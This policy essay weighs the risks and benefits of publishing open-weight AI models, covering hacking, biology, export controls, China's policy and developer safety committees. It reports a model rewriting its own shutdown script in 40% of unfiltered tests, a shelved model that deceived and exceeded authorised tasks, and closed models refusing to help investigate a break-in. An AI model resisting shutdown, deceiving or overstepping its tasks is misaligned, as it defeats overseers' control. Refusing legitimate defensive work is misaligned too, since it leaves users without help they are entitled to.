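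The rise in attacks fits Lambert's idea of an acceleration and followed GLM-5.3's release. But he does not trace the attacks to open models, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were also available by then, so it is hard to attribute any of the rise to one release. Even if some attacks involved an open model, not all of them would count as added risk, because some of the attackers could have used a closed model, at least until its developer noticed and cut them off.

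AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic precautions and AI-assisted defences. A bank probably does both already. A small clinic with an old server and no security staff may do neither, and cheaper attacks make it worth a criminal's time to look for such clinics.

Defenders have gained as well. Z.ai says it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that, in tests by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep, the earlier GLM-5.2 was about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, and cost roughly half as much to run.

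These results show that the models are useful for defence, but not that defenders needed the weights. Z.ai could have searched those 269 projects without publishing anything, just as Anthropic's partners found flaws using a closed model. The defenders who benefit from publication are those a closed developer has turned away or never considered. In July, for example, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the closed models it tried refused to help investigate a break-in. Cisco's open Antares models specialise in finding flaws in code.

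Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI considers this overstated. He argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Both have a point. A software maker that uses a model to fix a flaw protects every customer who installs the update, so one defender can outweigh many attackers. But a hospital may run equipment that nobody has updated for years.

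Open models have probably added some net risk in hacking so far, though it is unclear how much. They make attacks cheaper, but defenders with money and staff seem to have largely kept up. The balance could shift toward attackers as open models improve, which strengthens the case for giving defenders access first.

### Biology

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues saw little evidence that open models added to the danger of biological attacks. A model could describe pandemic viruses accurately, but accurate descriptions were also available on the internet. They cited two studies in which access to a language model was not significantly more helpful than internet access for finding the information an attacker would need. They also doubted that a lack of information was the main obstacle to an attack.

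Comparing a model with a search engine no longer captures what the model offers. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures and at working out why an experiment has failed. A beginner with the right instructions may still ruin the experiment, and a model may be able to tell him what he did wrong, which a website can't. This doesn't show that a beginner with a model could make a dangerous virus.

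The lag in biology is uncertain, because most estimates are for hacking or general ability. As one indication, the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI deliberately altered for its study did about as well on SecureBio's tests as o3, a closed model OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. If later open models have lagged by about as much, the abilities AISI described in December 2025 were probably available for download by mid-2026.

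A lag of that length helps defenders far less in biology than in hacking, because vaccines take much longer than software patches. Defenders could use a few months' warning to improve screening of synthetic DNA orders or to watch for unusual outbreaks, but they could not prepare for every virus someone might make.

In the earlier example, a developer could release a model six months ahead of its rivals. Suppose those six months would bring honest users $1 billion in benefits. If the only danger is $300 million of extra hacking damage, the developer should publish. But if the model would also create a 0.2% chance each year of a pandemic costing $10 trillion, six months of that risk has an expected cost of about $10 billion, so the developer should wait.

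If the yearly chance were 0.002%, the cost would fall to about $100 million and publication would make sense again. Nobody knows which figure is closer for a real model, and a relative standard hides this problem because each developer can cite the previous developer's guess. Testers can run an uplift trial, which measures only whether the altered model helps beginners get substantially further with safe stand-in laboratory tasks. A red line at that point would be crude and would sometimes keep a harmless model private, but it would rest on something people can observe before the weights are public.

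## Whether limits work when other countries keep publishing

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, copies spread within minutes, and a national rule restrains only the developers who obey it. Opponents of limits conclude that an American or European safety rule would keep companies there from publishing, while attackers would download a Chinese model instead. In their view, the United States or Europe would lose the benefits of its own open models without becoming safer.

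The facts behind this objection are mostly correct. Most Chinese labs publish their weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. By Raschka's count, the best American open model trails closed models by nearly twice as long as the best open model from any country does. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes would take about 37 minutes to download at 10 gigabits per second, a speed many data centres have, and smaller models would take far less time.

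But a rule in one country still matters if that country's developers are ahead of every open model. If Anthropic had wanted to publish the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026, an American rule could have stopped it, and no Chinese developer had a similar model to publish until about five months later. The objection is much stronger for American models that only match what Chinese companies have already released, but a relative standard would let most of those through. So the objection counts heavily against a red line in one country, but less against a rule aimed at models that would advance the open frontier.

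A partial rule reduces risk by less than the share of developers it covers. Suppose five developers, two American and three Chinese, each have an independent 20% chance of publishing a catastrophically dangerous model next year. The chance that at least one will is 67%. A rule that stops both American companies lowers it to 49%, so covering 40% of the developers removes only about 27% of the risk. Stopping four of the five would still leave a 20% chance.

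### Developers

A developer can keep weights from getting out in the first place, which no one who handles them later can do. But a national rule on developers does not cover foreign companies, thieves or leakers.

American export law has mostly not restricted the publication of model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the rule excluded open-weight models because officials judged that the benefits of publishing them still outweighed the risks. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send powerful weights to one customer in a restricted country, but not to publish them for anyone to download. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took effect.

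Congress could require a safety finding directly, but a developer might then sue on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025) think the amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they still class limits on open release as a prior restraint, an official barrier to speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include speech protections anyway. These usually include a short deadline for officials and a quick appeal to a judge, which would also ease some of Sacks's worries about a queue.

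The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export control on hosted models, issued as a letter telling the company that it needed a licence. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. The administration lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while people can get comparable abilities elsewhere.

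Other developers saw an opening. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model that any business could run on its own hardware, according to a July article in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese lab Sakana promoted a model as free of "the risk of export controls".

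These announcements show that the order helped sell models outside American control. They are weaker evidence that it failed as a safety measure, because Z.ai must have started building GLM-5.2 before the order. The model was also still worse at hacking than closed models, so it was not a full substitute for them.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints. Several possible chokepoints lie between a published file and the person who misuses it.

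### Hosting sites

Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could order it to remove a model, or make it liable for harm. That would stop many casual users and make it harder to find versions that have already been modified to not refuse requests. It wouldn't affect private copies, BitTorrent, or foreign sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

Removal also gets harder with time, because people build on a popular model. Luong counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face. A site can automatically recognise an exact copy of a banned file, but any fine-tuning changes the weights, so the copy no longer matches, and an uploader who wants to evade the ban won't say which model he started from.

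A hosting site could do more good by acting before a model spreads. Few developers release models as large as K3, so Hugging Face could reasonably ask each of them for a safety finding before listing the weights. Moonshot could post the files elsewhere, but it would lose some of the attention that makes an open release worthwhile. The site therefore has some influence over companies that want customers, though very little over a company that intends harm.

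### Cloud providers

Many users of the largest models rent the hardware or pay another company to run the model. A company that sells access to K3 through an API can apply the same service safeguards as a closed developer. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act against misuse. Requiring these safeguards by law would restore much of the protection lost when weights are published, at least for customers of companies that comply.

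A provider that only rents out machines could check who its customers are, but it would have to inspect their private files to find out which model they were running. An attacker's spending might not stand out, since a long attempt at a network attack with GLM-5.2 costs only tens of dollars.

Cloud rules would also miss foreign providers, criminals using stolen accounts, and anyone who owns enough hardware. They are more useful against amateurs than against a state or a rich criminal group, and they will cover less as capable models become small enough to run without the cloud.

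### Business users

Most American proposals against Chinese open models target the people who use them. An August 2026 article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, lists several. The president could declare a national emergency and restrict commercial transactions involving the models. The government could stop using the models in its own systems, require companies to disclose their use, or have intelligence agencies and financial regulators send warning letters.

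In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the US administration would almost certainly put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. But that list mainly restricts what others may sell to a company, so it would not by itself stop an American from downloading the company's weights.

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A ban on Chinese models would be difficult because it is unclear which models count as Chinese. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, asks how a ban would treat an American company running a model on its own servers, a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. If the ban covers every descendant, it applies to thousands of products whose makers may not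 know all the models they were built from. If it covers only the original model, a company can avoid it by fine-tuning the model slightly.

A ban on business use of Chinese models makes some sense if the worry is that they contain hidden flaws or make American companies depend on China. It would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because ransomware gangs would not comply. It could even help the gangs by denying the same models to defenders such as Hugging Face.

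MacCarthy instead proposes admitting foreign models that pass a safety test, which would at least give their developers a reason to have them tested. That reason is weak for a company that gives its weights away, because American businesses that run the model on their own machines may pay the company nothing. It is stronger for companies that also sell API access in the United States.

### Chips

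Chip controls let the American government slow Chinese developers without their consent. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding workarounds. Companies can get around limits on buying chips by using chips in another country over the internet. The Commerce Department has issued a rule to restrict this remote access (Kurland, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, 2026), but it is uncertain how strictly the department will enforce its controls. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China and robust enforcement, and expects a middle path.

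Chip controls slow the training of harmless and dangerous models alike, so they can't replace a safety finding. They also don't affect weights already online. An August article in Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. The extra time would still help safety if defenders use it.

A shortage of chips also gives Chinese companies a reason to publish weights. A company without enough chips to serve millions of users can let them run the model on their own machines. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to such constraints, and cites Chinese AI founders who put their country about two years behind the United States in computing power. So chip controls may delay a dangerous Chinese model but make its developer more likely to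 publish the weights.

### What Beijing wants

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He also asked them to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and ended with a call for better measures against loss of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that some observers ignored these remarks about risk when they took the speech as a promise that Chinese weights would stay public.

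China's 2023 rules on generative AI similarly commit the state to equal emphasis on development and security. They require services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. However, the rules cover services offered to the public in China, so they do little to limit what foreigners do with downloaded weights.

Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing, through the law or by other means. He infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Openness brings China prestige abroad, helps its start-ups attract investors and staff, and puts pressure on American companies' prices. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) also lists geopolitical influence and the wish to undermine American companies' revenue among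 the motives.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change this calculation, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the strongest models need expensive hardware. He thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could do so. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports that this threat was already worrying Beijing by July. According to Reuters reporting cited by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, including a possible ban on public release.

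In August, Cheung and Wang saw Chinese policy converging on three tiers. Developers would publish basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Western advocates of a safety finding have proposed similar tiers, but Beijing may judge sensitivity more by the risk to Chinese secrets than by the danger to the public.

The clearest sign of limits came on 16 October, when the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The main targets are top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). The table combines accounts from AsiaOne; the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026); and EconoTimes, in *China Proposes AI Cyber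 Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

| Treatment in the draft | Examples |
|---|---|
| Export prohibited | Core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data; AI agents that serve defence, core government affairs or key information infrastructure; generation of malicious code |
| Export restricted | Discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| Outside the controls | Use through an API, website or app; technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers |

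The draft distinguishes between hosted access to a model and possession of it, and a developer loses control once someone else possesses the model. It is less clear how the draft would treat a new open-weight release. Technology that is already public is exempt, and the ministry promises simplified licensing for open-source exports, but officials could still refuse a licence. If they count a first publication as an export, China will have its own requirement for official approval before release.

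In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* called the draft a potential shift away from China's long embrace of open-weight models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, had already predicted that the most powerful Chinese models were unlikely to remain free to download. In April, ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* also described commercial pressure on Chinese labs to keep their best weights private, because a company that spends heavily on training needs something to sell.

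For now, though, Chinese companies are still publishing strong models. The ministry told exporters to register certain technology transfers from 16 October and took comments on the draft until 15 November. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro that same month, despite its strong hacking ability. Officials either did not think the coming controls covered the release or did not object to it.

### A common test

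An agreement between the United States and China would answer the objection much better than either country's own rule. It would cover all five developers in the example. It would need to cover only some topics and the few companies that train frontier models.

The American and Chinese governments both have reason to want an agreement. A Chinese hospital with old software is as exposed to ransomware as an American one, and an epidemic would spread beyond the country where it began. China's Commerce Ministry cited malicious software that could threaten critical infrastructure as one reason for its October draft. The two governments could agree on a worst-case test for biological and cyber dangers and promise to keep a model's weights private if it fails. Each country's own institutes could test its developers' models, so neither government would have to hand unpublished models to the other.

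Published weights would make cheating fairly easy to detect, because foreign testers could download a suspicious model and repeat the test. By then it would be too late to recall that model, but a government that expected to be caught might be more careful with the next one.

There are good reasons to doubt that this will happen soon. A limit on publication would hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese companies lead in open models, while the leading American companies mostly sell closed ones. Chinese officials may therefore see a safety test as a way to protect American business, especially when the Trump administration has threatened sanctions over the same models. A detailed hacking test would also reveal something about each side's methods of attack. The two governments may also disagree about what makes a model dangerous. Webster notes that safety and security are generally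 the same word in Mandarin, and Chinese officials could want to count politically unwelcome answers as dangerous.

Biology is probably a better place than hacking for countries to start agreeing on limits. A government may want to keep powerful hacking tools for its own spies, but it gains nothing when an amateur in another country can make a biological virus. A shared delay in publishing is also more useful in biology, because defences take so long to develop.

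In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI, AsiaOne reports. They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The channel could help if, say, American testers discovered that a newly published Chinese model could disable power stations, because both countries could start protecting their grids. But the channel is for responding after something has gone wrong, and neither it nor the dialogue requires anyone to test a model before publishing it.

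Even a successful agreement would eventually need other countries to join. France and Japan have their own AI developers, such as Mistral and Sakana, and a developer that could not publish at home might move. Other countries' participation matters less while so few companies can train a frontier model, which is a reason to negotiate early.

### Countries that depend on open weights

The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese models accounted for more than half of the world's AI use, measured in tokens, in February 2026. It adds that open weights let local developers adapt a model and run it in their own country without relying on a foreign API. The Straits Times warns in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that if Beijing ended open-weight releases, start-ups and research institutions around the world could suffer more than China's own AI industry.

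These users would keep the models they already have. A hospital in Nairobi could keep running GLM-5.3, but within a year or two it might face attackers with much better tools. A university that had trained Qwen in a local language would have to keep using an ageing model or repeat the training on another. American open models are the obvious replacement, but they are further behind, and an American safety rule might prevent some of them from being published too.

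Under the October draft, foreign customers could still use Chinese models through an API. They would have to send their data to a company that Beijing controls, and they could lose the service as suddenly as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5.

Open weights don't make a country fully independent. A September 2026 article in Lawfare compares them to the subsidised telecoms equipment that China once supplied to Ethiopia. Ethiopia then needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power. The article argues that weights are similarly useless without the technology around them. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that one panel speaker warned of a "Huawei model on steroids", in which poorer countries rely on Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American systems. Still, a country that holds the weights can look for another supplier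 of chips or cloud services without giving up the model.

A temporary delay would harm these countries much less than permanent closure. If a developer held back a model for six months while software companies fixed flaws, a clinic in Ethiopia would still get the model eventually and could receive the patches in the meantime. A government that kept dangerous weights private for longer could offer vetted hospitals and universities abroad access through a monitored service. This would be at the government's discretion, because people in Ethiopia have no vote in the United States or China.

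## Developers and their safety committees as the judge

For now, the company that trained a model usually decides whether to publish its weights. Several companies have written policies for making this decision that give a safety committee some role. One of them, DeepSeek, released a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy is the first of its kind in China written specifically for open weights.

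### What a developer knows

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else. It chose the training data, so it knows which documents about viruses it filtered out. It can keep copies of the model from before refusal training, which makes it easy to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. It can also start testing during training, long before an outsider would see the model. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss relied on the company's own training methods and computing power, which few outside testers could match.

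A developer can also do more about a bad result than an outside judge, who can approve or refuse a release but can't repair the model. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

Developers can act quickly because they need no legal authority to stop their own work. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January to gain time for safeguards. A government would have needed a law allowing it to order the delay, and might have had to defend the order in court.

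But a developer is mostly an expert on its model. DeepSeek has no special knowledge of how many hospitals have patched their servers or how far a beginner would get in a laboratory. Skill at training models also doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much risk the public should accept.

### What it stands to gain

Suppose that publishing a model would bring its developer $300 million, through new customers and easier hiring, and everyone else $500 million. Suppose it also carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $100 billion, an expected cost of $1 billion. On balance, the release does an expected $200 million of harm. But a developer worth $20 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $200 million and it comes out at least $100 million ahead. These figures are invented, but they show that a developer can have a good business reason to publish a model that the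 public would be better off without, even if everyone at the company is honest about the risk.

The conflict of interest can also push a company to withhold a model's weights. A developer that sells access to its models has a commercial reason to keep the weights private, but could cite safety because it sounds better. Outsiders therefore need to see the reasons for a refusal as well as for an approval.

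The pressure probably affects small decisions more than the final verdict, such as how many weeks testers get, how strong an attacker they should assume, and whether to investigate a strange result. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o, a hosted model, into about a week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests were over. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. With a hosted model, a company can at least keep testing after the launch and fix what it finds.

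### Three kinds of committee

Companies set up safety committees so that the people who want to launch a model are not the only ones who judge it. How well this works depends on who the members are and whether they can stop a release.

A committee of employees understands the technology and can meet at an hour's notice. But its members' pay and careers depend on the executives whose plans they review, and many members will own shares that gain value from a successful launch.

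A committee of the company's board has more authority, because directors can overrule or even dismiss the chief executive. But directors usually have other jobs, and they learn about a model mostly from the staff who built it. In an ordinary company they also have a duty to shareholders, who would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

Some committees include outside members, who neither work for the company nor sit on its board. Biologists have long worked with such members. American institutions that follow the National Institutes of Health's rules on genetic engineering need a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of whom have no other tie to the institution. An outsider can object without risking a promotion. But the company usually chooses the outsiders, and the other members can easily outvote one or two of them unless the rules give outsiders' votes extra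 weight.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation includes persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, and includes a model copying itself, seeking power or resisting changes to its goals, according to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*.

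For each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They then compare the model with the strongest models anyone can download and with the leading closed models, and use the comparison to place it at one of three levels.

| Level | How the model compares in that risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
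|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and the committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

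DeepSeek assigns a level in each area separately and ignores overall rankings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Suppose a new model is mediocre at everything except biology, where it matches the best closed models. It would be L1 in three areas and L3 in biology, and DeepSeek could not publish the weights without showing a margin in biology. This is sensible because anyone who downloads an ordinary model gets its harmful capabilities along with the harmless ones.

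The policy also requires a separate approval before DeepSeek can publish the weights of a model it has already approved for its website. That answers one of the complaints about Anthropic's June framework, which left it unclear whether a hosted model and its published version could get different verdicts.

### Relative levels and fixed lines

DeepSeek combines a relative standard for deciding how much scrutiny a model gets with a red line at L2 and L3. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, adds that evaluators must record the severity and likelihood of each harm, the uncertainty in their estimate, and the release's marginal and cumulative contribution to risk. The record of cumulative risk is especially welcome because the comparison with rivals omits it.

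But a model's level can change when rivals publish theirs. Suppose DeepSeek's committee is worried about a DeepSeek model at L2 in biology. If Moonshot then publishes a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although the model itself has not changed. This is reasonable in one sense, because an attacker would now prefer Moonshot's model. Yet if Moonshot's release was a mistake, DeepSeek's rules would make it easier to repeat. DeepSeek promises not to release any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable, but at L1 it would judge that risk without a red-line analysis or a committee vote.

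Where L3 begins also depends on which closed models count. ChinaTechNews describes these closed models as leading models available through an API. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, so whether it qualifies is unclear. If DeepSeek excludes such restricted models, its own models will reach L3 sooner and face the stricter rule. If it includes them, L3 may rarely apply, because open models usually trail the closed frontier by several months.

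A safety margin is the distance between a model's estimated risk and the red line. For example, DeepSeek might set a red line at a model that helps beginners complete eight of the ten steps in a safe stand-in for dangerous laboratory work. If its new model gets them through five, the margin is three steps. Somebody still has to decide whether three steps are enough, given that people will keep improving the model after its release. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek leaves such decisions to expert judgement and sets no numerical limits. That is defensible while the science is so uncertain, but it gives the experts a great deal of freedom.

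### Tests without guardrails

Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek will test the model with its service filters turned off. Concordia AI's evaluation of a version of V4-Pro, commissioned by DeepSeek and published on 25 November, shows why this matters. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. Anyone who looked only at the hosted service would have badly underestimated how often the downloaded model does this.

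However, turning off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so the model could get a misleading score of zero, as gpt-oss did in biology before OpenAI trained it to comply. The published accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't mention any requirement to remove the refusals by fine-tuning before testing. Adding one would probably improve the policy more than any change to the committee, because evaluators who underestimate a model may put it at L1, and the committee would then never see it.

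### DeepSeek's committee

DeepSeek's AI Technology Ethics Committee has at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice-chairpersons. They come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

If each of the seven teams had one seat on DeepSeek's committee and a simple majority decided, the members from management, model, product and operations could approve a release over the objections of security, legal and policy. DeepSeek may use a different rule, such as unanimity, or may give security more seats. The voting rule matters as much as the list of teams, and outsiders would need to know it to judge how hard the committee is to persuade.

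China's national trial measures on ethics review, which took effect in December 2023, call for science and technology ethics committees with at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size and a similar name, but its listed members all come from inside the company. It may have permanent outside members whom nobody has reported, in which case DeepSeek could easily name them.

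According to ChinaTechNews, the policy requires strict organisational independence between the teams that evaluate models and those that manage releases. This rule is valuable because it should stop a product manager from pressuring the testers. But it doesn't make the final decision independent, because the product and model teams sit on the committee that receives the test results. That committee also both carries out the policy and supervises how well the company carries it out.

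DeepSeek's new policy requires better disclosure than the company has provided in the past. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao cite a South China Morning Post report that the company had evaluated its models for dangers to the public without releasing the results. DeepSeek must now confirm in each model card that it completed the risk evaluation, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results and give its reasons for the release. It must also describe the training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* had given the company a score of zero for explaining how it acquired its data.

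At L3, however, DeepSeek has to document the safety margin only internally, and ChinaTechNews notes that the company makes no commitment to publish the full analysis. As things stand, the public will see less of the reasoning behind these releases, the most dangerous ones, than behind any others. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of what a model can do with a virus might help someone use it. But DeepSeek could publish the size of the margin and its measurement method without publishing the dangerous answers.

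Liu doubts whether companies will keep promises like these when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek announced its policy only days ago, so it has no record of following it yet. If the committee delayed an L2 model while a rival was about to publish, that would be much better evidence of DeepSeek's commitment than the policy's wording.

### OpenAI's committee of directors

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to oversee his own company's launches. He left that September, when OpenAI made it an independent board committee. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and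 Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI said the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

The committee's authority gained stronger legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business and made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee can now halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI, but not on the board of the business. When directors of the business decide safety questions, they must consider the company's mission and not shareholders' profits.

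On paper, this is much stronger than DeepSeek's arrangement. Nobody on the committee works for the product team, and officials outside the company have an interest in whether it keeps its commitments. But in November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. So outsiders can't tell whether the committee has prevented several bad releases or approved everything.

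OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, its main decision about open weights, shows the problem. Altman postponed the release in July 2025 to allow more safety tests. According to the model card published with the model in August, the Safety Advisory Group, a staff body, reviewed the worst-case tests and concluded that the model had not reached the company's High level of danger. The card reports no ruling by the directors' committee. The directors may well have discussed the model, but the published finding was made by employees about their own company's product.

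The thresholds can also change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, and to make one only if it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Even so, a committee that enforces the company's rules would then be enforcing weaker ones, partly because of a competitor's actions. The directors' power to halt a release that passes the thresholds is therefore important, if they are willing to use it.

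A safety committee could find its authority hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The dispute was about much more than safety, and the directors explained themselves badly. But their successors know that formal authority over a chief executive has little effect if employees and investors take his side.

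### How Meta's criteria changed

Meta was for years the best-known American publisher of open weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models should be safer than closed ones because more people could examine them. He added that Meta could afford to release its weights because selling access to models was not its business.

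Meta published formal criteria in its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, covering hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would stop developing any model that would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios it had identified, if it could not reduce the risk. If a model would help significantly without making the attack possible by itself, Meta would limit access to a small research team until safeguards had lowered the risk. It could release a model that offered no significant help.

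The word "uniquely" in Meta's framework makes its standard partly relative, because a model can't uniquely enable an attack that another available model would also enable. Meta's own leaders apply the criteria, so the framework limits the grounds for their decisions but leaves those decisions with them.

Five months later Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By 2026 the company had a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, and was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. Growing concern about safety would explain the change in tone, but so would a wish to keep expensive research from competitors, who had built on Llama for free. Meta could make its reason clear by stating, each time it keeps a model private, whether the model failed the safety criteria or the company simply preferred not to share it.

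### GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies sometimes withhold their own products from release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

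OpenAI gave up a major launch despite fierce competition, which is evidence that internal testers can persuade a company to hold back a model. It is weaker evidence about open weights, because the planned release was not open-weight. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Customers would have complained, and some might have sued, so OpenAI's commercial interests and safety standards both favoured waiting.

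Open weights will often produce a harder case. A model could be honest, obedient and popular with businesses, but still give a terrorist useful help with a virus once somebody had removed its refusals. Its customers would have nothing to complain about, since the danger would fall on other people. The Astra decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a model that misbehaves, but gives little idea of what the company would do with one that behaves well and is dangerous when misused.

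### The test in India

A safety committee can also fail because the developer doesn't consult it first. In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, Roose (2024) reported a claim by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article came out, it confirmed that Bing had included some results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had approved the tests only afterwards.

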